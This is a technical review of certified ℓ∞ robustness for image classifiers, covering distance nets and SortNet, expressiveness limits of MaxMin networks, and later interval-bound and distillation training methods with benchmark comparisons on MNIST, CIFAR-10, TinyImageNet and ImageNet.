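Earlier in 2022, Sebastian Neumayer's group showed that an activation with three linear pieces is enough to approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, and asked whether this extends to several variables. For the ℓ∞ norm it does not, even with two variables, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the limitation comes from the constrained weighted sum rather than the activation.

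### Distance neurons as logic gates

As in the universal approximation proof, a single distance neuron computes the maximum of its inputs if its stored values and bias all equal the same large negative number. On zeros and ones, this maximum is the OR of all d inputs. The neuron can also negate or ignore individual inputs. With a bias of −1, the stored values are as follows.

| Use of the input | Stored value | Distance if the input is 0 | Distance if the input is 1 |
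| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as it is | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| negated | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ignored | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The largest distance is 2 if any condition holds and 1 if none does, so the neuron outputs 1 or 0 after subtracting 1. For "x₁ or not x₂", the neuron stores (−1, 2). The input (0, 1) gives max(1, 1) − 1 = 0, and the other three Boolean inputs give 1.

Two layers of such neurons can represent any Boolean function. The reason is that every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, and an AND is a negated OR. Take exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It equals "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁". The first layer computes the negations of the two ANDs:

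- h₁ = "not x₁ or x₂", with the stored vector (2, −1)
- h₂ = "x₁ or not x₂", with the stored vector (−1, 2)

The second layer computes "not h₁ or not h₂" with the stored vector (2, 2).

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Building a score for the opposite label in the same way gives a classifier. At every corner, one score is 1 and the other is 0, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2.

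The construction for order statistics is similar. The second largest of three numbers is

max( min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃), min(x₂, x₃) ),

and each minimum is a negated maximum of negated inputs. The first layer needs one neuron for every group of k inputs, and the second layer takes the maximum. This can require a great many neurons. For the tenth largest of 20 numbers there are 184,756 groups, and the count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Deeper distance nets can do the same with far fewer neurons, for example by sorting the inputs step by step.

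### Why MaxMin networks need many layers

MaxMin also computes maxima and minima, but only of two numbers at a time. In the argument for AND, the changes in a neuron's output over all moves could add up to no more than those in its inputs. The output of a MaxMin unit depends on two weighted sums, so the total can double in every layer that uses MaxMin. For a MaxMin network with M layers, this weakens the limit on approximating order statistics to

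error ≥ 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

A network with d inputs and no more than log₂ d layers can't get the error below 1/4, however wide it is. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the error of a four-layer network is at least 0.495. Conversely, a depth proportional to log₂ d is enough to compute every order statistic exactly, because MaxMin units can implement known sorting circuits. Finding the maximum of 5,120 numbers requires 13 successive layers of pairwise comparisons, while one distance neuron can do it in a single step.

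For Boolean functions in general, MaxMin networks need a depth proportional to d. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove this by reducing the network to a circuit of logic gates:

1. On the corners of the cube, no value inside the network can vary by more than 1, but the output has to vary by exactly 1.
2. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 can vary by 1 only if every input that it uses does so too. It is then possible to put the entire weight, as 1 or −1, on just one of those inputs.
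3. The weights now only select neurons and sometimes flip their sign. MaxMin turns each selected pair into its OR and its AND, so the network is a circuit of gates with two inputs each.
4. A circuit of this kind with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. By a classic result of Claude Shannon, most Boolean functions of d inputs need a number of gates on the order of 2^d/d. M must therefore grow in proportion to d.

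Slightly more than d layers are also sufficient. The universal approximation theorem for MaxMin networks therefore implies little about the shallow networks that people had trained.

The comparison somewhat overstates the distance net's advantage. It needs only two layers, but for most Boolean functions those layers would have to be exponentially wide, so neither architecture could represent such a function at a realistic size. The difference matters more for simple functions such as the maximum.

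The reduction to circuits may also help explain why MaxMin networks are hard to train. In a talk in December 2022, Bohang Zhang pointed out that when such a network fits a Boolean function, its weights only select neurons, and the fit depends mostly on its biases. Training then has to find a very sparse set of weights in a very deep network.

### The SortNet neuron

GroupSort layers and distance neurons both rely on order statistics. GroupSort computes them explicitly, and the distance neuron uses only the first one, the maximum. SortNet combines the two. Its neuron computes

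wᵀ sort( σ(x + b) ), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1,

where b holds a separate bias for each input, σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation such as the absolute value, and sort arranges the results from largest to smallest. The neuron's output is a weighted sum of the sorted values, so w₁ always applies to the largest value, whichever input it comes from. Adding a constant, applying σ, sorting and taking the weighted sum can't enlarge a perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and the half-margin certificate applies unchanged.

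A SortNet neuron becomes a distance neuron if σ is the absolute value, w is (1, 0, …, 0) and b holds the negated stored values. It can also reproduce GroupSort with any group size by adding a different large constant to each group, which keeps the groups apart when the whole vector is sorted, and subtracting the constants afterwards.

SortNet has an advantage over GroupSort here because each of its neurons has its own biases. A large bias moves an input to the front of the order, and a very negative one moves it to the back, where it can get zero weight. In a GroupSort layer, reordering the inputs for one neuron would also affect the others in its group.

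The drawback is that sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training very slow. It would also be hard to optimize, as Anil and colleagues had found with full sorting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore gave up learning w and fixed it to a geometric series,

wᵢ = (1 − ρ) ρ^(i−1),

with a single number ρ between 0 and 1 for the whole network. With ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. With ρ = 0, only the maximum counts and the network is a distance net again.

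### Training with random masks

Geometric weights make it possible to estimate the weighted sum without sorting, by setting each value to 0 with probability ρ and taking the maximum. If the values are non-negative, the expected maximum is exactly the weighted sum.

For example, take the values (3, 1) and ρ = 0.5. The weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the weighted sum is

0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75.

The random mask has four equally likely outcomes.

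| Values kept | Maximum |
| --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 | 3 |
| only 3 | 3 |
| only 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 |

Their average is (3 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.75. In general, the k-th largest value is the maximum if the mask keeps it and drops all k − 1 larger ones. This happens with probability (1 − ρ) ρ^(k−1), which is the weight wₖ.

During training, each mask turns the SortNet into a smaller distance net, which goes through an ordinary training step. Dropped neurons' outputs don't need to be computed, so a layer between two masked layers takes (1 − ρ)² of the usual computation, or 49% at ρ = 0.3. Graphics cards work best when they apply the same instructions to many images, so groups of 32 images share a mask. The method also trains more weights, since the second-largest difference determines the output whenever the largest is dropped.

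The equality holds for one neuron with fixed inputs. In a deep network the inputs are also random, so the average over masks may not match the finished network exactly. This can affect accuracy but not the certificate, because the finished network doesn't use masks. It computes the sum from the ten largest values and ignores the rest, whose weights add up to at most ρ¹⁰, or about 0.000006 for ρ = 0.3. Setting these small weights to zero preserves the Lipschitz property, so the certificate is exact for the network that runs.

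The rest of the training method comes from the distance net, including the ℓp relaxation and mean shift normalization, but not the layers initialized to copy their input. The loss combines scaled cross-entropy with a hinge loss applied only to correctly classified images. It differs from the late 2021 loss only by a constant on misclassified images, so the two losses have the same gradient when their settings match.

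### Results

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained every SortNet eight times and reported the best run in their main comparison. The distance net's figures on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are medians of eight runs, so the table also gives SortNet's median. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the SortNet has a small ordinary network on top, as in the 2021 hybrid.

| Test | SortNet, best run | SortNet, median | Distance net, new loss | Best IBP or CROWN-IBP |
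| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.07% | 97.95% | 97.95% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.38% | 93.20% | 93.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 56.94% | 56.47% | 54.12% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 40.39% | 40.08% | 40.06% | 34.97% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 18.18% | 17.64% | 11.04% | 17.64% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 9.54% | 9.41% | – | 8.73% |

On CIFAR-10, SortNet improves most clearly on the distance net at 2/255. SortNet without the top network has a median of 56.22% there, which accounts for most of the improvement. COLT did better, with 60.5%, but it is far slower to certify. At 8/255, where distance nets were already strongest, the medians of SortNet and the distance net are nearly equal. On TinyImageNet, SortNet's median equals the result Shi and colleagues had published for IBP. They report only one result for this dataset, so the lead of SortNet's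 best run is weak evidence that SortNet is the better method.

On 64×64 ImageNet, the best earlier certified accuracy was 8.73%, from Kaidi Xu's version of CROWN-IBP. SortNet's certified accuracy was higher in all eight runs, but its clean accuracy was lower (14.79% versus 16.23%). Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

SortNet's larger version, which produced the best ImageNet and TinyImageNet results, has about four times as many neurons. Each neuron in its first layer takes a 60 by 60 pixel patch as input, and the network applies it at four positions in the 64 by 64 image. Because the four positions share parameters, the computation grows fourfold while the parameter count barely changes on TinyImageNet.

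The training times below are seconds per epoch on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 64×64 ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SortNet | 14.0 | 39 | 715 |
| SortNet, larger version | – | 156 | 2,192 |
| Distance net, new loss | 18.9 | 55 | – |
| IBP (Shi and colleagues) | 70.4 | 284 | – |
| CROWN-IBP (Xu's group) | 45.0 | 1,256 | 16,269 |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call certified training with SortNet "free" because an epoch takes about as long as one of ordinary training. On ImageNet, an epoch of CROWN-IBP takes more than 22 times as long as an epoch of the smaller SortNet model, which had a median certified accuracy of 8.93%. The larger model took four days to train for 300 epochs on two graphics cards.

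SortNet's total training time is less impressive on CIFAR-10, where it trains for 3,000 epochs, or nearly 12 hours. At these speeds, the distance net takes about 7 hours and IBP with its short schedule about 3. When trained for 1,800 epochs, roughly as long as the distance net takes, SortNet had 56.05% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 39.81% at 8/255. It kept most of its lead at the smaller radius and fell slightly behind the distance net at the larger one. Training the distance net for 3,000 epochs didn't help, possibly because of overfitting.

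Certification is also slower than for a distance net, since finding the ten largest values takes longer than finding the maximum. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes 8.00 seconds instead of 1.73, which is still negligible.

Interval-based training soon surpassed most of these results. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports that ordinary networks reached certified accuracies of 63.78% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 26.39% on TinyImageNet and 11.87% on 64×64 ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same method reached 35.27%, about five points below SortNet.

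### Failure with 200 classes

The distance net's 11.04% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, came from training with the late-2021 loss. This is well below the 16.31% that the hybrid had reached with the original recipe. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried a range of target margins and of starting and final cross-entropy weights, and suspected that the approach doesn't suit large datasets with many classes.

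The architecture, not the loss, may be the cause. The network's clean accuracy was only 12.57%, so its problem was telling the classes apart rather than proving robustness. It was the only distance-based network in the TinyImageNet comparison without an ordinary network on top. The 2021 hybrid and both SortNets had one, and the SortNets used a loss of nearly the same form. An ordinary network on top probably helps more with 200 classes than with ten. The comparison doesn't include a distance net with both the new loss and a top network, which would have separated the two explanations.

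Results on CIFAR-100, which has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but divided into 100 classes, suggest that a shortage of data also plays a part. Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet and the plain distance net on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, both without a top network. SortNet had a certified accuracy of 9.20% and the distance net 9.36%. When they added a million synthetic images to the training data, SortNet rose to 17.28%, so its loss can work with 100 classes. The distance net rose only to 10.45%.

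### Order statistics or less overfitting?

SortNet's gain could come from the extra order statistics, as the theory suggests, or from the random masks. Masking is very similar to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues mention reduced overfitting as a possible side benefit of masking.

Their ablation varies ρ from 0 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed. Certified accuracy usually peaks around ρ = 0.3, often more than five points above the result for ρ = 0, which is the plain distance net. They take this as evidence that using all the order statistics makes a better network. But changing ρ changes both the network's neurons and the strength of the masking, so the ablation can't separate the two effects. The distance net also does worse in this test than it does with its own training recipe.

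Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet at 8/255 with and without dropout, and with and without generated images, and their results suggest that the masks are responsible.

| Training data | With dropout | Without dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 only | 39.72% | 37.44% |
| with 10 million generated images | 41.32% | 41.78% |

The figures are the better results from two training lengths. On the original data, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy by more than two points and widened the gap between clean accuracy on training and test images from 4.16 to 12.89 points, a clear sign of overfitting. With plenty of generated images, dropout no longer helped.

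In SortNet, ρ is the dropout rate. Altstidl and colleagues don't say whether they removed dropout by setting ρ to 0, but if they did, their best network was a distance net trained with SortNet's recipe. The additional order statistics would then have brought no benefit once there was enough data. The 0.46-point difference between the two networks trained with generated images is too small to show that the additional order statistics do harm, since the same team found that changing only the random seed can shift results by 0.5 to 1 point.

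This is also compatible with the theorems. A two-layer distance net can already represent every order statistic, so SortNet doesn't add new functions. It can only represent some functions with fewer neurons. The best values of ρ were also small. For the plain SortNet at 8/255, the best ρ was 0.15, which gives the largest difference 85% of the weight.

### Other norms and other designs

The impossibility results don't apply to Euclidean robustness. The larger of two numbers shows why. It is

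max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2,

so a network with the activation |x| can compute (x + y)/2 and |x − y|/2 and then add them. Under the ℓ∞ constraint this addition isn't allowed, because its two weights of 1 add up to 2. Under the Euclidean constraint, one can compute (x + y)/√2 and |x − y|/√2 instead and multiply both by 1/√2. Every weight vector then has length 1, as required. Absolute values are therefore as expressive as MaxMin for Euclidean robustness, but weaker for ℓ∞ robustness. For norms between the two, it isn't known where the change occurs.

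Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left open whether MaxMin networks with a Euclidean constraint can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) studies the related question of which activations allow a 1-Lipschitz network to express all continuous, piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that this is possible for functions with a single output if the network has ReLU layers with skip connections and also takes maxima and minima of pairs of values. These networks contain more than weighted sums and MaxMin, so the result doesn't settle the original question.

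The theorems also assume that the guarantee comes from stacking 1-Lipschitz layers. A method that bounds several layers jointly might avoid the limit. In the example with min(x₁, x₂)/2, the scores are ½-Lipschitz, so a method that computed this tighter bound would double the certified radius from 1/4 to 1/2. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest studying whether ordinary networks with such bounds could be robust enough, though certifying them would take more computation.

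SortNet uses only a small part of its general definition. The weights w are the same geometric series for every neuron, and ρ has to be chosen by trial and error. Learning a separate ρ for each neuron would require gradients through the random masks, and the paper leaves this to future work. Only the overlapping patches in the larger version make use of the fact that the inputs are images, and the paper names convolutional versions as an open problem.

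## Interval-bound training since 2022 and how the two approaches compare

Until 2022, most certified training methods for ordinary networks minimized a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. The methods that have since overtaken SortNet at small radii combine interval bounds with attacks during training, so their training loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. They then use branch and bound to certify the trained network. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, they have barely improved on plain IBP.

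### Losses between an attack and a bound

The true worst-case loss on an image is hard to compute, but PGD and IBP give lower and upper bounds that are easy to compute. The loss at a point found by PGD is too low if a worse perturbation exists, and the loss from IBP is usually too high. Training on the PGD loss gives networks that verifiers can't verify, while training on the IBP loss lowers clean accuracy.

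SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller's group published in 2023, applies IBP to only part of the allowed perturbations:

1. Run PGD to find a harmful point within ε of the image.
2. Choose a fraction τ and, if necessary, move the point towards the image until a box of half-width τε around it fits inside the full box.
3. Push the small box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting worst-case scores.

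With τ = 1 this is plain IBP, and with τ = 0 the box shrinks to a point and the method becomes adversarial training.

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP come from the 2023 paper on expressive losses. They keep the full box and mix the results of attack and bound with a weight α. CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss,

m = (1 − α) · m(attack) + α · m(IBP),

while MTL-IBP mixes the two losses,

L = (1 − α) · L(attack) + α · L(IBP).

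For example, suppose a network with two classes has the margin 1 − |x| and computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The image is at x = 0 and ε is 0.4. The worst perturbations lead to 0.4 or −0.4, where the margin is 0.6. IBP overestimates the maximum of |x| as 0.8, so its margin is only 0.2. SABR with τ = 0.25 moves the attacked point from 0.4 to 0.3 and propagates the interval [0.2, 0.4] around it. ReLU(−x) is zero throughout this interval, so IBP is exact and returns the true worst-case margin of 0.6.

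| Training signal | Margin | Cross-entropy loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| SABR, τ = 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | – | 0.518 |
| IBP | 0.2 | 0.598 |

The 2023 paper calls a loss expressive if a single parameter between 0 and 1 moves it continuously, and always upwards, from the attacked loss to the IBP loss. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all meet this definition.

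The best value of α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP, so training is almost entirely adversarial, with just enough weight on the bounds to keep the network verifiable. At 8/255, it uses α = 0.5 for both.

MTL-IBP improved on IBP more at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, the original MTL-IBP network had 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP in 2021. At 8/255, it had 53.35% and 35.44%, compared with 48.94% and 34.97%. A plausible reason is that a network must keep its intervals narrow to be verifiable at the larger radius, which limits how much using attacks in training can help.

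The gain in certified accuracy at 2/255 also depends on the verifier. Linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of test images for the original MTL-IBP network, and branch and bound added almost 12 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points at 8/255.

### Better tuning in CTBENCH, 2024

By 2024, each new method came with its own code and settings, so it was hard to tell whether a gain came from the method. Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBENCH to reimplement the main methods in one library and tune each with a grid search of up to 250 runs.

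In CTBENCH, the differences in certified accuracy almost disappeared at 8/255, with plain IBP at 35.28%, SABR at 35.34% and MTL-IBP at 35.41%. At 2/255 the newer methods kept a clear lead, with 64.41% for MTL-IBP and 55.99% for IBP. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy, sometimes at the expense of clean accuracy. At 2/255, its MTL-IBP network had 1.2 points higher certified accuracy than the original and 1.3 points lower clean accuracy.

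### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

In February 2026, Alessandro De Palma, first author of the expressive-losses paper, tried to give certified networks some of the higher accuracy of adversarially trained ones. He used distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher).

His method, CC-Dist, starts by training a teacher on PGD's adversarial examples. Teacher and student share the same architecture, a convolutional network with seven layers called CNN-7. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in its features, the values that enter the last layer. For each feature, CC-Dist forms an interval [l, u] by mixing the student's value on the attacked image with its IBP bounds, using the same α as the loss. If t is the teacher's value on the unaltered image, the penalty for that feature is

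max{ (l − t)², (u − t)² }.

For t = 1 and the interval [0.7, 1.1], the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. A small α makes the student match the teacher mainly under attack, while a large α makes it match over the whole interval.

De Palma trained each network six times with and without the penalty. These are the averages.

| Test | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
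| | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |

Distillation improved all three accuracies in the tests at small radii. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy by a percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs. The students are much easier to verify than their teachers. At 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. At 8/255, it certified none for the teacher and 35.8% for the student. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations" at the larger radius and proposes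 trying distillation on Lipschitz networks.

In June 2026, Melis, Martínez del Rincón and Sharma presented a simpler method, AD-CERT, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It resembles MTL-IBP, but the attacked half of the loss uses the teacher's class probabilities instead of the label:

L = (1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) ) + α · L(IBP),

where x′ is the attacked image and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The IBP half still uses the true label.

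The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the divergence is smallest when the student's cat score exceeds its dog score by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. With a hard label, training keeps pushing the scores apart. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

This works only if the student is trained on attacked images. Without the IBP term, a student trained to match the teacher only on unaltered images had 81.32% clean accuracy at 8/255 but 0.52% under AutoAttack. Matching the teacher on attacked images raised AutoAttack accuracy to 41.64%, close to the teacher's 42.48%.

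AD-CERT's best networks certify 65.08% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% of TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures are the highest published for ordinary networks at either radius. AD-CERT's advantage over CC-Dist is uncertain. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.80%. But De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, so the shared settings probably suited CC-Dist badly. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning, especially of the teacher, might narrow the gap. In the published results, AD-CERT leads by half a point in certified accuracy, while CC-Dist has over two points more clean accuracy.

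### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Changing α and other settings of a certified training method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. When a paper reports only one network per method, the differences between methods may therefore only reflect different choices of this trade-off. To address this, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the methods by their Pareto fronts. A Pareto front contains the networks that no other network beats on one accuracy without losing on the other.

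They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all on CNN-7. For each method and test, an optimizer tried 300 combinations of settings in three runs, using earlier results to predict which combination was most likely to extend the front. It could vary the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack, the training radius, and the weights that balance the losses. Branch and bound would have been too slow to run on every trial, so the search used interval and linear bounds. They then verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

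The table lists clean and certified accuracy for CTBENCH's networks and for the points from the new fronts that Kaulen and colleagues compare with them.

| Test | Method | CTBENCH, 2024 | Retuned, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
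| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Some of the apparent progress since 2019 came from poorly tuned baselines. In CTBENCH's figures for 2/255, MTL-IBP leads CROWN-IBP by 11 points of clean accuracy and 7 of certified accuracy before retuning, but by less than 4 points on both afterward. One reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss (controlled by κ), a step that turned out to matter for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

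At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front and differ little. Plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the retuned column. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled and recommend that future research focus there. Progress also seems to have stalled on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where retuned IBP reached 94.00%, slightly more than AD-CERT's 93.98%.

The newer methods have an advantage at the smaller radii, but inadequate tuning had hidden part of it on TinyImageNet. With better tuning, SABR gained more than 11 points of clean accuracy and 6 of certified accuracy there. MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, reaches 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT and 27.88% for CC-Dist's listed network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, another point on SABR's trade-off curve has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist. The distillation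 papers compared their methods with less thoroughly tuned baselines, so they can't show how much a teacher would add to a well-tuned network.

These figures are probably all somewhat too high. Researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the new fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of this loss may come from training on fewer images, if they trained the final networks without the set-aside ones.

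### The results side by side

In the following tables, "retuned" marks networks from the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues. The CC-Dist figures come from the single run that De Palma compares with other published results. SortNet's figures come from its best runs, and the distance net's are medians except on TinyImageNet.

**CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255**

| Network | Year | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
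| SortNet | 2022 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Distance net | 2021 | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 2024 | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| IBP, retuned | 2026 | 50.98% | 35.35% |

No ordinary network in the 2026 studies exceeds SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39%. The best is 4.55 points lower, at similar clean accuracy, and all of them also score below the plain distance net from 2021. The only result above 40.39% is SortNet's own 41.78% from 2023, which used generated training images.

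A better verifier wouldn't put AD-CERT ahead of SortNet. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so no verifier could certify more than that. Its teacher, an attack-trained network with 73.55% clean accuracy and no robustness proofs, has only 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is within two points of SortNet's proven accuracy.

**CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255**

| Network | Year | Clean | Certified |
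| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| SABR, retuned | 2026 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| SortNet with a small ordinary network on top | 2022 | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| Distance net | 2021 | 60.61% | 54.12% |

Here SortNet trails by 8.1 points and the distance net by 11. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher than the distance net's accuracy on unperturbed images.

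**TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255**

| Network | Year | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| SortNet with a small ordinary network on top | 2022 | 25.69% | 18.18% |
| Distance net with a small ordinary network on top | 2021 | 21.82% | 16.31% |

SortNet is 12.5 points behind, and the three leading networks all certify more images than it classifies correctly.

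**64×64 ImageNet, ε = 1/255**

| Network | Year | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 28.17% | 13.96% |
| CC-IBP, De Palma's rerun | 2026 | 25.94% | 13.69% |
| SortNet with a small ordinary network on top | 2022 | 14.79% | 9.54% |

**MNIST, ε = 0.1**

| Network | Year | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 2024 | 99.18% | 98.37% |
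| SortNet | 2022 | 99.01% | 98.14% |
| Distance net | 2021 | 98.93% | 97.95% |

**MNIST, ε = 0.3**

| Network | Year | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP, retuned | 2026 | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 98.46% | 93.40% |
| Distance net | 2021 | 98.56% | 93.20% |

On MNIST, ordinary networks lead by less than a point at both radii. One of these, 0.3, is large, so the size of the radius alone doesn't determine which approach performs better. On CIFAR-10, distance-based networks might lead by as much at 16/255 as at 8/255, since the distance net was 4.6 points ahead at 16/255 in 2021, but none of the three 2026 studies tests that radius.

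The lead at 8/255 doesn't extend to Lipschitz networks in general. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with a Euclidean Lipschitz constraint and 81.6% clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the network's accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255, so its certified accuracy at 8/255 can't exceed 21.0%. The network was trained for Euclidean perturbations, so this is an unfair test of the architecture.

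### Few benchmarks still test distance nets

None of the recent comparisons retrained a distance-based network. Both distillation papers copy SortNet's 2022 figures, and neither lists the plain distance net. CTBENCH apparently has no SortNet results, since Melis and colleagues take their figures from CTBENCH wherever they can but use the original paper for SortNet. Kaulen and colleagues tested only IBP-based methods. The 2025 paper on Euclidean networks compares those networks with IBP, SABR and similar methods under ℓ∞ attacks but leaves out SortNet, the strongest network at 8/255.

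Researchers still use SortNet as a test model when they need an exactly known Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10 to build a detector that rejects suspicious images. At ε = 0.1, the detector caught every successful attack in the test and rejected 10.5% of unaltered images. A detector based on SortNet's certified radius also caught every successful attack but rejected 22.0% of unaltered images.

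### What a certificate costs

Distance-based networks certify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in seconds. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, and verification took about 12 days for the 50,000 test images of 64×64 ImageNet and up to eight hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 time averages up to 3 seconds per image, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for SortNet. The hardware differed, but far too little to explain a factor in the thousands. De Palma acknowledges that verification takes too long to check individual inputs in real time.

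Verification can take longer at smaller radii because more of the proofs rely on branch and bound. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks for MTL-IBP's front and 1,585 hours on those for SABR's. Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut this to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts unchanged. They recommend designing training methods so that networks can be verified with little compute, instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

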